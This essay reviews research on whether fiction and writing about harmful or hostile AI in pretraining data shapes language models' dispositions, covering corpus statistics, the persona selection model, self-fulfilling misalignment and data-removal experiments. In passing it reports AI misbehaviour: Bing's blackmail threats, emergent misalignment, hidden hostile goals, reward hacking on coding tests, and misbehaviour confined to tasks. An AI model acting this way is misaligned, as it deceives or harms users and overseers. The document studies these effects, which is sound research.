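# Does Fiction About Harm in Pretraining Data Change What Language Models Are Disposed to Do, or Only What They Know?

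## What the question means and how much fiction models read

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text, including fiction, much of which shows people lying, threatening, torturing and killing. The question is whether such fiction changes how a model behaves or only teaches it what bad behaviour looks like. If stories about villains make a model act more like one, developers have a reason to remove them before training. But if the stories only add to what a model can recognise and write, removing them would make it worse at judging human conduct and writing fiction, without making it safer. Psychologists have long debated whether violent films and games have a similar effect on people, and their evidence offers a useful comparison.

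### From raw text to the Assistant

A language model predicts the next word. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) illustrates this with the first line of *Moby-Dick*. Systems that grew out of Claude Shannon's work in 1948 estimated the probability that "Ishmael" follows "Call me" by counting how often it did so in a collection of text. A large language model instead uses a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which can also handle sequences that never occurred in its training text. Training adjusts those numbers to make the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) as small as possible, where xₜ is the word that really came next and x₁ to xₜ₋₁ are the words before it. This formula has no separate term for who is speaking, so it applies in the same way to a poisoner's soliloquy and a pharmacist's leaflet.

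Developers call the collection a corpus and measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most companies keep their corpora secret, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes its own, so its Olmo 3 models are a good example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage, pretraining, that uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about three-quarters of them from web pages and most of the rest from academic documents and code. The next stage, midtraining, uses 100 billion tokens of selected material, with an emphasis on mathematics, code and questions with answers. The term has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out, but the stage is typically much shorter than pretraining and uses more specialised documents. After a further short stage on long documents, the result is a base model, which continues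 whatever text it receives, such as the opening of a ghost story or a quarrel on a forum.

Post-training turns this text predictor into something people can talk to. Developers train it on example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with rewards for good answers. This takes little data compared with pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe up to the reward step, lists 2.1 million examples and 150,000 pairs. Post-training produces the Assistant, the character that answers unless someone asks the model to play another.

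A model is therefore trained on nearly all of its fiction before the Assistant exists. Any effect of that fiction on the Assistant has to persist through post-training. Researchers cannot observe this effect directly if they study only the base model, because a base model has no default speaker whose behavior they could test.

### Where the fiction comes from, and how much there is

OpenAI's first GPT model, released in 2018, was trained on BookCorpus, a set of seven thousand novels that included plenty of romance and fantasy. Google's BERT was trained on the same set together with Wikipedia. BookCorpus was useful because it contained complete texts with their sentences in order. Roland and So also describe a common belief among engineers that the language of fiction is rich enough to cover all kinds of social situations, a belief that few of them have examined. They cite a count by Alex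 Reisner in *The Atlantic* that found fiction makes up about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training set of Meta's LLaMA. For newer commercial models the evidence is indirect, but *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) makes a strong circumstantial case that they too were trained on whole books and not only on excerpts from web pages. Developers also have reason to want fiction because users ask for it. *Common Corpus* (2025) cites a finding that over 30% of user requests involve stories, role-play or poetry, a kind of writing that web text supplies poorly.

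Olmo 3 has no separate collection of books, so most of its fiction comes from web pages. Common Crawl, the nonprofit whose archive of web pages underlies most corpora, estimates that it provides 70–90% of the training tokens for nearly all large language models. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists fandom.com, which hosts fan-written guides to fictional worlds, among the most frequent sites in Common Crawl. The Organization for Transformative Works runs Archive of Our Own, a library of amateur fiction. According to its *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive*, stories from the library had entered Common Crawl before the organisation asked the crawler to stay away in December 2022, and the organisation cannot remove them from existing datasets. *Trigger Warnings* (2022) counted 7,866,512 works in the library, of which 571,525, about 7%, carried the site's warning for graphic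 violence. Authors may decline to use the warnings, so the true share is probably higher.

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) gives the best figure for fiction on the web as a whole. It used a small classifier, trained to imitate a large language model's choices, to sort web pages from a cleaned 200-billion-token Common Crawl corpus into 24 formats. The "creative writing" format, which includes short stories, chapters of novels, poems and song lyrics, made up 1.9% of the tokens. One widely used filter, which keeps pages of educational value, cuts that share to 1.3%, while another, which favours text resembling chatbot conversations, raises it to 5.4%.

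If the 1.9% share held for the 4.5 trillion web tokens in Olmo 3's mix, creative writing would come to about 86 billion tokens, the equivalent of several hundred thousand full-length novels. This is only an illustration, because the actual share may differ. Olmo 3's developers gave extra weight to science and software pages, which should lower the share, but they also built a quality filter similar to the one that raised it.

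Topic counts are a poor measure of how much fiction models read. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) report in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* that 33 million of Olmo 3's roughly 3.89 billion pretraining documents, a little under 1%, are labeled "Literature". Olmo 3's developers adopted this label from a topic scheme by Wettig and colleagues. It includes literary criticism, linguistics and philosophy, while a book excerpt about a first date belongs under "Social Life".

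Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, measured how story-like individual passages are in Dolma, an earlier open corpus of three trillion tokens. They left out its code, mathematics and scientific papers and sampled the twelve remaining sub-corpora in Dolma's proportions: 63% general web crawls, 21% news crawls, 6% Wikipedia and the related MegaWika, 5% Project Gutenberg (books out of copyright) and 5% the forum site Reddit. Human annotators rated 400 three-sentence passages on eleven features, including conflict, concreteness and "focalization", the degree to which a passage presents events through one character's eyes. A language model then labelled 25,000 passages for each of two training sets, and classifiers trained on those labels scored about 13 million passages from 3.7 million documents.

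Gutenberg and Reddit score high on focalization and conflict and low on anchoring in a definite time, while Wikipedia shows the opposite pattern. Pages about crime and law score high on conflict but low on focalization. Much of the harm in a corpus is therefore probably described from the outside, as in a court report of a punch outside a nightclub. Accounts from the wrongdoer's point of view are likely to be rarer and to appear mainly in fiction and personal posts.

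Scores also vary widely within each source. The spread within a source is, on average, 96% of the spread across the whole sample, and for Reddit it is 109%. Adding or removing a source such as "books" or "Reddit" is therefore an imprecise way to change how much villainy a model reads, since it changes much else too. Johnson and colleagues don't report an overall share of narrative, because they drew three-quarters of their passages from text that an earlier classifier had marked as story-like. Narrative also includes nonfiction, so a true account of an assault can score as a thriller does.

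Even if we knew exactly how much of the training data is fiction, we would not know how much it affects a model. Hamilton and Mimno had four current models write 20,000 stories, and 88.3% of them contained at least one of eleven words, including "Elias", "Mara" and "lighthouse". Yet only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories (3.9%) in Olmo 3's post-training data contain any of these words, and the words are even rarer in pretraining text and published novels. Word frequency in the training data was therefore a poor guide to what the models wrote. Hamilton and Mimno suspect this is because post-training steers models towards the safest available stories.

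### Four things that "influence" can mean

Suppose a model's training text includes many novels in which a nurse torments a patient. The model may then recognize cruelty in a new scene where a nurse withholds painkillers as a punishment. Researchers test this kind of recognition with labelled passages or multiple-choice questions and score the answers for accuracy. The model may also write a chapter in which such a nurse is frightening. Readers or other models judge this writing skill by grading how convincing the character is. *PingPong* (2024), a role-playing benchmark, automates this kind of test by having one model imitate the user and several others judge the performance.

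Both abilities are knowledge, in the sense of what a model can recognise, describe or portray on request. A disposition is what the model tends to say, endorse or do as the Assistant, with no part to play. For example, a model endorses cruelty if a user asks for its own view and it replies that a difficult patient deserves the pain. Researchers test for this by asking direct questions without assigning a role, and they usually report a misalignment rate, the share of cases in which the model picks or produces the harmful option. A model acts cruelly if it controls a hospital's medication system and cancels the patient's dose to stop the complaints. Researchers test for such actions in simulated workplaces, where the model has tools such as email or a database and the harmful step would help it finish its task. The questions and scenarios differ between studies, so a rate of 20% in one and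 40% in another doesn't show which model is worse.

A model's knowledge can grow without any change in its disposition. Roland and So trained two versions of BERT on two billion words each, one on Wikipedia alone and one on a mixture that was a quarter novels. On passages from novels that were in neither version's training data, the Wikipedia version guessed a hidden word correctly 54% of the time and the mixed version 66%. Even on Wikipedia text, where it was slightly worse overall, the mixed version was better at predicting words used to write about people, such as pronouns, "know", "want" and "could". But BERT fills in blanks and has no Assistant, so it had no conduct for the novels to change.

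Post-training can also change what a model is disposed to do without removing what it knows. It teaches the model which character to speak as, but the model can keep its ability to write other characters. For example, an Assistant that would never threaten a user can still draft a blackmailer's letter for a thriller.

The separation has limits that complicate experiments. A model that doesn't understand how blackmail works cannot commit it. If researchers removed crime fiction from a corpus and then saw fewer harmful acts, the model might have lost either the inclination or the competence. To tell which, they would also need to run the recognition and portrayal tests, where unchanged scores would suggest that the model had lost the inclination. Testing what a model endorses also can't replace testing how it acts. A model may condemn an act in conversation but commit it during a task, because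 a question about right and wrong looks much like the examples in which post-training rewards a decent answer, while the twentieth step of a long task with a deadline does not.

### Kinds of harmful text

People arguing about "dark" training data often group together three kinds of text that differ in who does the harm and in what they claim about the world. The oldest kind is fiction about human villains, from Iago to the murderer in a paperback thriller. The second is fiction about hostile AI, such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which HAL 9000 kills crew members. Its villain is an AI, as the Assistant is, and the claim that science fiction taught a model to blackmail concerns only this kind. The third is non-fiction about AI risk, including research papers and essays arguing that an AI system might deceive the people who oversee it. It may contain no story, and it presents the bad behaviour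 as a serious forecast. Most of the direct experiments vary text about AI, so applying their results to fiction about human villains requires further argument.

The standard tools for sorting a corpus do not separate these kinds. Wettig and colleagues sort text into 24 topics and 24 formats, but none is reserved for AI, so a story about a murderous computer counts as creative writing and a paper on deceptive AI counts as academic writing about science and technology. Toxicity measures do not separate them either. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) notes that the definition of toxic language behind one finding about BookCorpus includes flirtation and anything sexual, along with threats and insults. A filter built on that definition would remove some harmless romance and might keep a murder story written in polite language.

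Logs of dark roleplay are a fourth kind, in which a person and a partner improvise a scene of abuse, captivity or violence. When both are human, the scene usually takes place on a forum, and *The Oscars of AI Theater* (2024), a survey of role-playing with language models, describes such forums as holding a vast amount of material. When the partner is a chatbot, the record is a chat log. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) found that sexual role-play made up 12% of the interactions in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, while sexual content made up less than 1% of the leading sites in a common web corpus. Developers use WildChat in post-training, and it supplies 302,406 of the 2.1 million examples that *Alignment Pretraining* lists. Hamilton and Mimno trace about 59,000 of Olmo 3's post-training stories to WildChat and note adult content in several of the stories' topics.

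Villains are harder to find in WildChat. *RoleFUZZER* (2026) found no dense body of confrontations with an antagonist there to use as starting material for its tests, so it used 32 scenarios written for the paper. None of these figures measures how much violent roleplay a pretraining corpus contains. Even a small number of such logs could deserve separate study, because when developers use a chat log for post-training, a murderer's lines can appear where the model learns to give the Assistant's own replies, rather than as the words of a character whom a narrator describes, as in a novel.

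## Theories of how reading about villains could change the Assistant

Before post-training begins, a model can already write in the voices of many characters, including murderers. Whether those characters affect the Assistant depends on how well the model keeps them separate from it, and researchers disagree about this. Some think each character stays in its own setting and appears only when a conversation calls for it. Others think post-training builds the Assistant from characters the model already has, so it matters which characters those are. Two more specific worries are that forecasts of AI misbehaviour could help cause it and that patterns from stories could carry over into ordinary work.

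### Role-play

The simplest way to build a chatbot is to give a base model a short hidden script that introduces a helpful assistant and shows it answering a few questions. The model then continues the script. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares the result to improvised theatre. The user's messages can add to the description of the character or override it, so a conversation can lead the model into a part that its designers never intended. In February 2023, for example, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot reported threats of blackmail and declarations of love. The rejected lover and the computer that attacks people to protect itself are both stock characters in fiction, and a suitable conversation can lead the model to play either.

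Shanahan and colleagues argue that a base model never settles on a single character. They take up the pseudonymous writer janus's 2022 idea that the model is a simulator that maintains many possible characters, each with its own probability, and that the conversation gradually rules some of them out. They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions, in which a chatbot agrees to think of an object, answers the player's questions and finally reveals the object. If the player has it generate the final answer again, it may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, because it never chose one. They think the same is true of characters. When a user tricks a chatbot into being abusive, the model has shown that it can produce an abusive character, but they see no reason to think that this character is the model's true self.

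If this is right, more villain novels would give a model more villains to play and make it better at playing them, but it would play them only in conversations where a villain might plausibly speak. Even so, Shanahan and colleagues point out that a model with access to email or a bank account can do real damage while it plays a part. The part also doesn't have to come from villain fiction. Most characters who say "I" in the training text are human beings who are afraid to die, so a chatbot that pleads for its own survival may be drawing on ordinary people, and removing the villains would not remove that motive.

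Their argument concerns base models, and they say it is unclear how well it holds after post-training. Developers now reward models for keeping one stable, well-behaved personality, which an improviser with no fixed part would not have. According to the *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, an introduction to janus's writings, this change made janus start over.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, extend the idea to post-trained models in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns many personas in pretraining, from real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AIs, and that post-training selects one of them and refines it into the Assistant.

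The persona selection model, stated formally, treats post-training as evidence about what the Assistant is like. After pretraining, the language model in effect assigns a probability to each of a set of hypotheses, such as that the Assistant is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example raises the probability of the hypotheses on which the Assistant would give that example's answer to its input, and lowers the rest. After many examples, the helpful hypotheses dominate, but the others keep some probability, and the text of a particular conversation can still raise it.

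This explains an otherwise odd result called emergent misalignment. Researchers fine-tuned a model to write code with security flaws that nobody had asked for, and in unrelated conversations the model began to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues reason that someone who slips flaws into other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so each example made a malicious Assistant more probable. The same training doesn't have this effect when the request openly asks for insecure code. They compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

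A murderer in a novel speaks as a character in a book, which gives little evidence about how the Assistant behaves. Roleplay logs are less clear-cut, because a villain can speak in the Assistant's place. The persona selection model implies that training on these logs should do little harm if the user plainly asked for the scene, and more if the AI turned cruel unprompted.

Some evidence suggests that the Assistant draws on stories about AI. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, which mentioned not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a standard example in writing about AI takeover, and post-training is unlikely to have rewarded that goal. But the researchers supplied the premise that the model had a secret goal, so the test shows which character it falls back on when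 given that premise, not that it had such a goal beforehand.

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) tests a less obvious prediction. If the Assistant is drawn from the personas learned in pretraining, a base model should recognise its hidden traits. Amram told a post-trained Olmo 3 model that it secretly wanted to hurt the user but had no opportunity to, and so should act helpfully. The model then answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier hands over too much change, and Amram discarded every answer that looked even slightly suspicious. Amram used the base model to compute the log probability of each remaining answer, xᵢ, under two descriptions of the speaker, one secretly hostile and one neutral. Amram then summed log P(xᵢ | hostile) − log P(xᵢ | neutral) over groups of 30 answers. A high total suggests that the answers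 came from the model with the hostile instructions.

These totals separated the hostile version from the ordinary one with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When asked directly which version had written the answers, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 and the model that wrote them scored 0.36. So the base model had already learned something about how a secretly hostile assistant writes, even when it gives good advice. But the hostility came from an instruction, so the experiment doesn't show that post-training builds the Assistant's own character from the same material.

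Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found that an internal pattern for an "evil" persona forms within the first 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining, and that strengthening this early pattern still makes the post-trained model's answers more evil. This supports the view that post-training works with characters the model already has. It also suggests that a model can learn a villain persona from fairly little text, so removing some of the villain fiction from a corpus would probably not stop the model from learning one.

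Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant's character explains everything a model does. One possibility they consider is that a model might simulate a whole story with the Assistant in it. The Assistant could then be sincerely helpful at first and still turn bad later, as the chemistry teacher does in the television series *Breaking Bad*, because the story follows a familiar plot. If so, the plots of fiction could affect a model's conduct even if post-training had chosen a thoroughly decent character.

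### What the weights imply

The role-play accounts and the persona selection model both treat a model's behaviour as a mixture of characters, which can be written as a formula:

P(action | context) = Σ P(action | persona) × P(persona | context)

We multiply each persona's chance of taking the action by that persona's weight in this context, then add up the results. The formula is a simplification because it assumes that the context affects the action only by changing which persona is speaking.

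Suppose there are only two personas, a helper who does harm 0.1% of the time and a villain who does harm much more often. The 0.1% figure is invented.

| Situation | Villain's weight | Villain does harm | Harm overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 60% | 1.3% |
| The model learns to portray villains better | 2% | 90% | 1.9% |
| Post-training then lowers the villain's weight | 0.1% | 90% | 0.19% |
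| An unfamiliar context restores the weight | 2% | 90% | 1.9% |

The starting probability of harm is 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 1.3%. Fiction can raise it by teaching the model what a competent villain would do (the portrayal) or by making a villain a more likely speaker (the weight). The weight matters far more at the starting point, where one extra percentage point of weight adds about 0.6 points of harm and one extra point of villainy in the portrayal adds only 0.02. After post-training has cut the weight to 0.1%, the better portrayal raises the total only from 0.16% to 0.19%, and over half of that 0.19% comes from the helper's lapses.

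The last row of the table is the worrying one, because the villain is as capable as ever and post-training may have lowered the villain's weight only in the kinds of conversation that the training covered. There is some evidence that this happens. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who gave standard safety training to a model that had become broadly misaligned. The model then behaved well on prompts that looked like chat but still misbehaved when it had to carry out tasks. This fits the idea that the villain has more weight outside chat, but a model that had learned separate habits for chat and for tasks would behave the same way.

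Fiction can also affect the Assistant through the link between a character and the Assistant. Suppose extra crime novels raise the villain's weight from 30% to 40% at the opening of a thriller. If the model treats thrillers and chats as unrelated, the villain's weight in a chat stays at 2% and harm stays at 1.3%. But if one-twentieth of the increase carries over, the weight in a chat rises to 2.5% and harm rises to 1.6%. The competing accounts differ mainly on the size of this link, which word counts don't measure.

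*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) suggests that the link between a character in pretraining data and the Assistant can be weak before post-training. It reports on models whose pretraining text gave a chosen persona good values from the first token. At the end of pretraining, such a model scored 52.1% on a test of those values, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could easily be chance. On questions about AI risk, its misalignment score averaged 3.9 points lower than the ordinary model's during pretraining. Most of the difference between the models appeared only after a form of post-training that tied the persona to the Assistant. If villains work the same way, much of what a model learns about them will go unused unless post-training connects them to the Assistant. However, the persona was designed for the experiment, unlike villains in novels, so the result may not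 apply to them.

### Self-fulfilling misalignment

Stories and essays about AI may already have that connection, because the Assistant is an AI too. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the idea that a model trained on predictions that AIs will deceive people and resist shutdown may learn to predict the same of the Assistant, and those predictions determine how the Assistant behaves. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued for this idea in March 2025 and proposed ways to test it. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner also called it still "pretty hypothetical". *Alignment Pretraining* has since found such an effect in a controlled experiment.

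The argument also applies to text without a villain or a story. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so. A research paper predicting that AIs will lie could affect a model in the same way. But in the experiment, the instruction to be Pangolin linked the description to the model's own behaviour, and nothing in the model's other training opposed answering in German, whereas a great deal of post-training opposes lying.

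nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, offers a reason why a model would need such descriptions at all. Developers at first gave the Assistant only a thin character, little more than helpful, honest and harmless, and left the model to fill in the rest. In the discussion that followed *the void*, nostalgebraist complained that people who write about AI are endlessly specific about how it could go wrong and vague about what a good one would be like. Whatever fills the gaps is therefore likely to be bad. The remedy nostalgebraist prefers is to describe the AI we would want in as much detail as the ones we fear.

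Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, replying to nostalgebraist, agreed with most of the essay but thought that post-training would overwhelm any such effect. Hubinger imagined a model with only a good persona and a bad one, and guessed that more discussion of AI risk might shift their relative weight by a couple of bits. Two bits multiply the odds by four, so a bad persona with an illustrative weight of 2% would rise to about 7.5%. If post-training then shifted the weight by, say, ten bits the other way, it would divide the odds by 1,024. The bad persona would end up with a weight of 0.008%, compared with 0.002% without the extra text. It would still be four times as likely, but too rare to matter.

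This works only if the two personas behave differently during post-training. A reply to Hubinger in the discussion of nostalgebraist's essay pointed out that many characters would behave well throughout training, including some that are only pretending, and that pretraining text may determine which of them the model ends up with. Suppose pretraining makes an impostor one-thousandth as likely as a sincere helper, and extra stories about hidden traitors raise this to four-thousandths. If the impostor and the helper give the same answers on every training example, each example changes both likelihoods by the same factor, so the ratio stays at four to a thousand however long post-training lasts. On this reasoning, a torturer in a horror novel is a minor concern because post-training easily rules him out, while a character like Iago, whom other characters in Othello call honest, is a bigger one.

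Vivek Hebbar expected training to depart so far from Bayesian updating that Hubinger's point would at best halve the worry, and he suggested studying how well early biases survive later training. Jan Kulveit feared that heavy post-training could entrench something worse, such as a persona "really fluent in doublethink". Marks, writing before *The Persona Selection Model*, was closer to Hubinger. Developers will sometimes reward bad behaviour by mistake, for example when a model passes a coding test by writing in the expected answers, and Marks thought no amount of encouraging text would hold up against that. Whether this is still true is an empirical question, but Marks and colleagues now recommend adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data.

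Deleting the bad examples could leave a model unable to recognise a fraudulent invoice or a manipulative user. Janus objected in the same discussion that a safety method that fails once a model encounters certain ideas will eventually fail, because those ideas are everywhere. Penalising a model for mentioning them could be worse than leaving them in the data. Janus gave the example of Sydney, the persona behind Bing's threats. A model that learns never to mention Sydney still knows about Sydney, and has also learned to conceal that knowledge. Janus would prefer that post-training teach a model to discuss what Sydney did and to distinguish itself from Sydney.

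### Patterns that leak out of stories

Fiction might also influence a model that never takes on a villain's role. *Misgeneralization of Fictional Training Data as a Contributor to Misalignment*, a forum post, suggests that models learn a common plot, in which an AI's goals diverge from those of its creators, and apply it too broadly, to real situations that look similar. The model needn't represent those situations as fiction. Someone who knows courtrooms only from television might similarly expect a surprise witness at a real trial.

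The main objection to the leakage theory is that fiction is full of signs that it is fiction. Chapter headings, dialogue in quotation marks and a narrator who knows the characters' thoughts all help a model predict the next word. A model that gave poisonings the same probability in pharmacy leaflets as in detective novels would predict both badly, so pretraining would correct it and thereby discourage leakage. In Amram's experiment, a short description of the speaker was enough to change the probability that base models assigned to the same bland advice, which shows how sensitive they are to this kind of framing.

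Genre cues protect the Assistant only while they are reliable. A solicitor's emails about a contested inheritance contain much of the same material as a detective novel but lack cues such as chapter headings. A model can also respond too strongly to a cue. Marks and colleagues describe a model that researchers had trained to answer like the good Terminator of the second film. When told that the year was 1984, in which the first film is set, it behaved like the murderous one. The model had kept the two characters separate, but a date was enough to switch it from one to the other, and few developers would think to test for that.

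There is also evidence that traits can spread between characters, although in this case they spread from the Assistant to another character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user promises to set one of two tasks depending on a coin toss, one harmless and one about poisoning a city's water. The text broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it in the user's voice. It chose the side that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time, while the base model, over many versions of the test, typically gave the two sides about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences had affected what the model wrote as the user. This makes it more plausible that a villain's traits could spread to the Assistant, but post-training had worked on the Assistant's preferences intensively, and no one trains a model that intensively on a villain.

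A second objection is that most stories punish their villains, so a model should learn that crime ends badly. It probably does, but the punishment comes at the end of the story, and a model that follows the pattern in the middle of a task has reached only the crime. Clear-cut villains may even make matters worse, because in much popular fiction the man who cheats at cards also turns out to be the murderer, which teaches a model that small wrongs and large ones go together. The persona selection model explains emergent misalignment by this kind of association. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues used training documents to break the conceptual link between reward hacking (scoring well by a trick instead of doing the task) and bad behaviour in general, and that the broad misalignment then disappeared. Fiction with more mixed characters, who cheat but are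 otherwise decent, might therefore be safer training text than a morality tale, although nobody seems to have tested this.

### Where the predictions differ

A single harmful answer would fit any of these theories. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary the training text or the situation and see what changes.

Researchers could train one copy of a model on extra crime novels and another on extra novels about murderous computers, then give both the same post-training. If the role-play account is complete, both copies should write better villains on request and neither should behave differently in ordinary use. If misalignment is self-fulfilling, only the computer novels should change the Assistant, and essays forecasting AI deception should change it at least as much, since they make claims about real systems. The persona selection model implies that any effect should be larger the more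 the villain resembles the Assistant, so a treacherous butler could matter more than a pirate. Leakage depends on how similar the situations are, so a story about a clerk who sabotages his replacement could affect a model that is about to be replaced, even though the clerk is nothing like the Assistant.

The wording of a test should matter too. The forum post on misgeneralization proposes describing the same event, an AI learning that a newer model will replace it, in either dramatic or plain language, and asking a model either to write a story about it or to predict realistically what will happen. More misbehaviour in the realistic predictions after dramatic wording would suggest that the language of fiction shapes answers outside fiction, but role-play would produce the same result. The plain version is more informative because removing the dramatic cues should mostly eliminate role-played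 villainy, but not a plot that the model has learned too broadly. The test would also need a version in which the model itself has to act, since predicting what another AI would do is different from doing it.

Researchers could also vary the amount of post-training. If Hubinger is right, more post-training should shrink the difference between models pretrained on different text until it is negligible. If pretraining text determines which of several well-behaved characters a model ends up with, the difference should disappear from ordinary tests but remain in situations where the model has evidence that nobody is checking.

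## Experiments that remove books or toxic text from pretraining

The most direct test of dark fiction's effect on a model is to pretrain one copy with it and another without. No published experiment appears to have done this for fiction about human villains alone, but researchers have removed all the books from a corpus, and others have added, deleted or rewritten abusive and dangerous text. Their results suggest that harmful text makes a base model's output worse but also improves its ability to recognise harm, which later training can use.

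### Removing the books

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment that comes closest to removing dark novels from pretraining. They used the Pile, a public collection of 22 sources ranging from court filings to medical papers, and grouped the sources into nine domains. They trained one model on the whole collection and nine others, each with a different domain removed. The models had 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), small by today's standards, and none went through the post-training that produces an Assistant.

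To measure toxic generation, they gave each model the opening of a text and had it write 25 continuations. The Perspective API, a classifier trained on comments from online forums, then scored each continuation for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity groups. They ran this test separately on toxic openings, non-toxic openings, and openings that mention gender, race or religion. To measure toxicity identification, they fine-tuned each model to pick out hateful or stereotyping text and tested it on new examples.

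Removing books, about 7% of the data, lowered the toxic-generation score by 6.2 and the toxicity-identification score by 1.3. Removing Wikipedia, 2% of the data, raised the toxic-generation score by 4.2. A base model's output depends on the whole mix of training data, so removing polite text such as Wikipedia can make the output more toxic without adding any toxic text.

| Toxic continuations | Full Pile | No books | No Wikipedia |
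|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic openings | 88.9% | 87.4% | 89.0% |
| Non-toxic openings | 45.4% | 43.5% | 49.4% |
| Openings about gender, race or religion | 4.6% ± 0.7 | 4.0% ± 0.8 | 4.8% ± 0.6 |
| Combined score | 0 | −6.2 | +4.2 |

The first two rows give the chance that a model writes at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, and the third gives the average share of toxic continuations. The combined score appears to be the average percentage change across the three tests, since that calculation matches the published figures to within rounding. Most of the 6.2 therefore comes from the fall from 4.6% to 4.0%, which is a large relative change, but the margins of error overlap. The books made a difference of two percentage points on non-toxic openings. Some of these differences may be chance, because cost limited Longpre and colleagues to training each model once.

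Even if the effect is real, villains in the books may have little to do with it. The books in the Pile stand out for profanity and sexual content, which the classifier penalises. It probably wouldn't flag a passage in which a character calmly plans a poisoning. Removing a similar amount of text from web pages recommended by Reddit users lowered toxic generation almost as much, by 5.2.

"Books" is also a mixed category, combining Project Gutenberg and a set of unpublished novels with Books3, a general library that includes plenty of non-fiction. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to separate fiction from non-fiction. Adding books and newspapers to the training text of Norwegian models tended to improve performance on a range of tasks, but adding fiction seemed to make it worse. The study measured how well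 the models did their tasks, not how they behaved.

A base model that continues a drunk's tirade with more swearing is making a good prediction of what the drunk would say next, not endorsing the tirade. It also has no Assistant character, so a test of toxic completions can't reveal such a character's disposition.

Removing the books also made the models worse at answering questions. Longpre and colleagues tested the models on 27 sets of questions. Without books, the average score fell by 2.7 and the score on common-sense questions fell by 6.5. Only removing Common Crawl, about a quarter of the data, hurt performance more.

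### What else novels teach

Roland and So's comparison of two BERT models helps to explain what a model loses when novels are removed from its training data. One model was trained only on Wikipedia and the other on Wikipedia and novels, and each generated fifty sentences. About half of the Wikipedia-only model's sentences sounded like a gentleman scientist discussing government or nature, and the rest like a database of popular culture. About half of the other model's sentences contained dialogue, and another quarter described someone's thoughts or actions. The novels also introduced violence as something for characters to talk about and judge. In one sentence, a speaker blames another "for dating people and killing the culprits".

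Roland and So then looked at novels that neither version had been trained on and picked, for each of fifty authors, the passage where training on fiction had improved prediction most. Every passage had at least two characters, and nearly all came from a turning point in the plot, such as a fight, a love scene or the discovery of a clue. In one, a woman in a hospital bed sees a man clench his jaw and realises that he wants to argue. Across all the test passages from novels, the version trained on fiction gave the hidden word about twice the probability, on average, that the other version did.

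So novels taught BERT most about scenes in which people want things from each other and have to guess each other's thoughts. Stories about threats and betrayals have many such scenes. A filter that removed violent fiction would probably remove some good material for learning to read intentions, which a model needs to do to notice that a user is being manipulated. Gentler novels might teach the same skill, but we can't tell from Roland and So's experiment because they varied novels only as a group.

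### Adding toxic text on purpose

Longpre and colleagues found the same trade-off when they filtered a web corpus by toxicity instead of removing a whole source. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text generated the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying toxic text. The models trained with the opposite filter, which removed the least toxic documents, were the best at identifying it.

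Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether this still matters once developers have corrected the model. Their argument starts from the idea that a neural network represents a concept, such as toxicity, as a direction in its internal activity. A network has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

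Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

Here vᵢ is the unit vector in the concept's direction, and the dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another.

Suppose a model represents toxicity, anger and medical vocabulary as three lines in only two dimensions. If the lines are evenly spaced, 60 degrees apart, each concept has an entanglement of 0.5. Pushing the model's activity one unit away from toxicity then also moves it half a unit along the medical line, so a model that stops insulting people may get worse at describing an injury. If the toxicity line is instead 80 degrees from both of the others, its entanglement falls to 0.17, and the same push moves the activity only 0.17 units along each of them. But anger and medical vocabulary are then only 20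 degrees apart, with an entanglement of 0.94.

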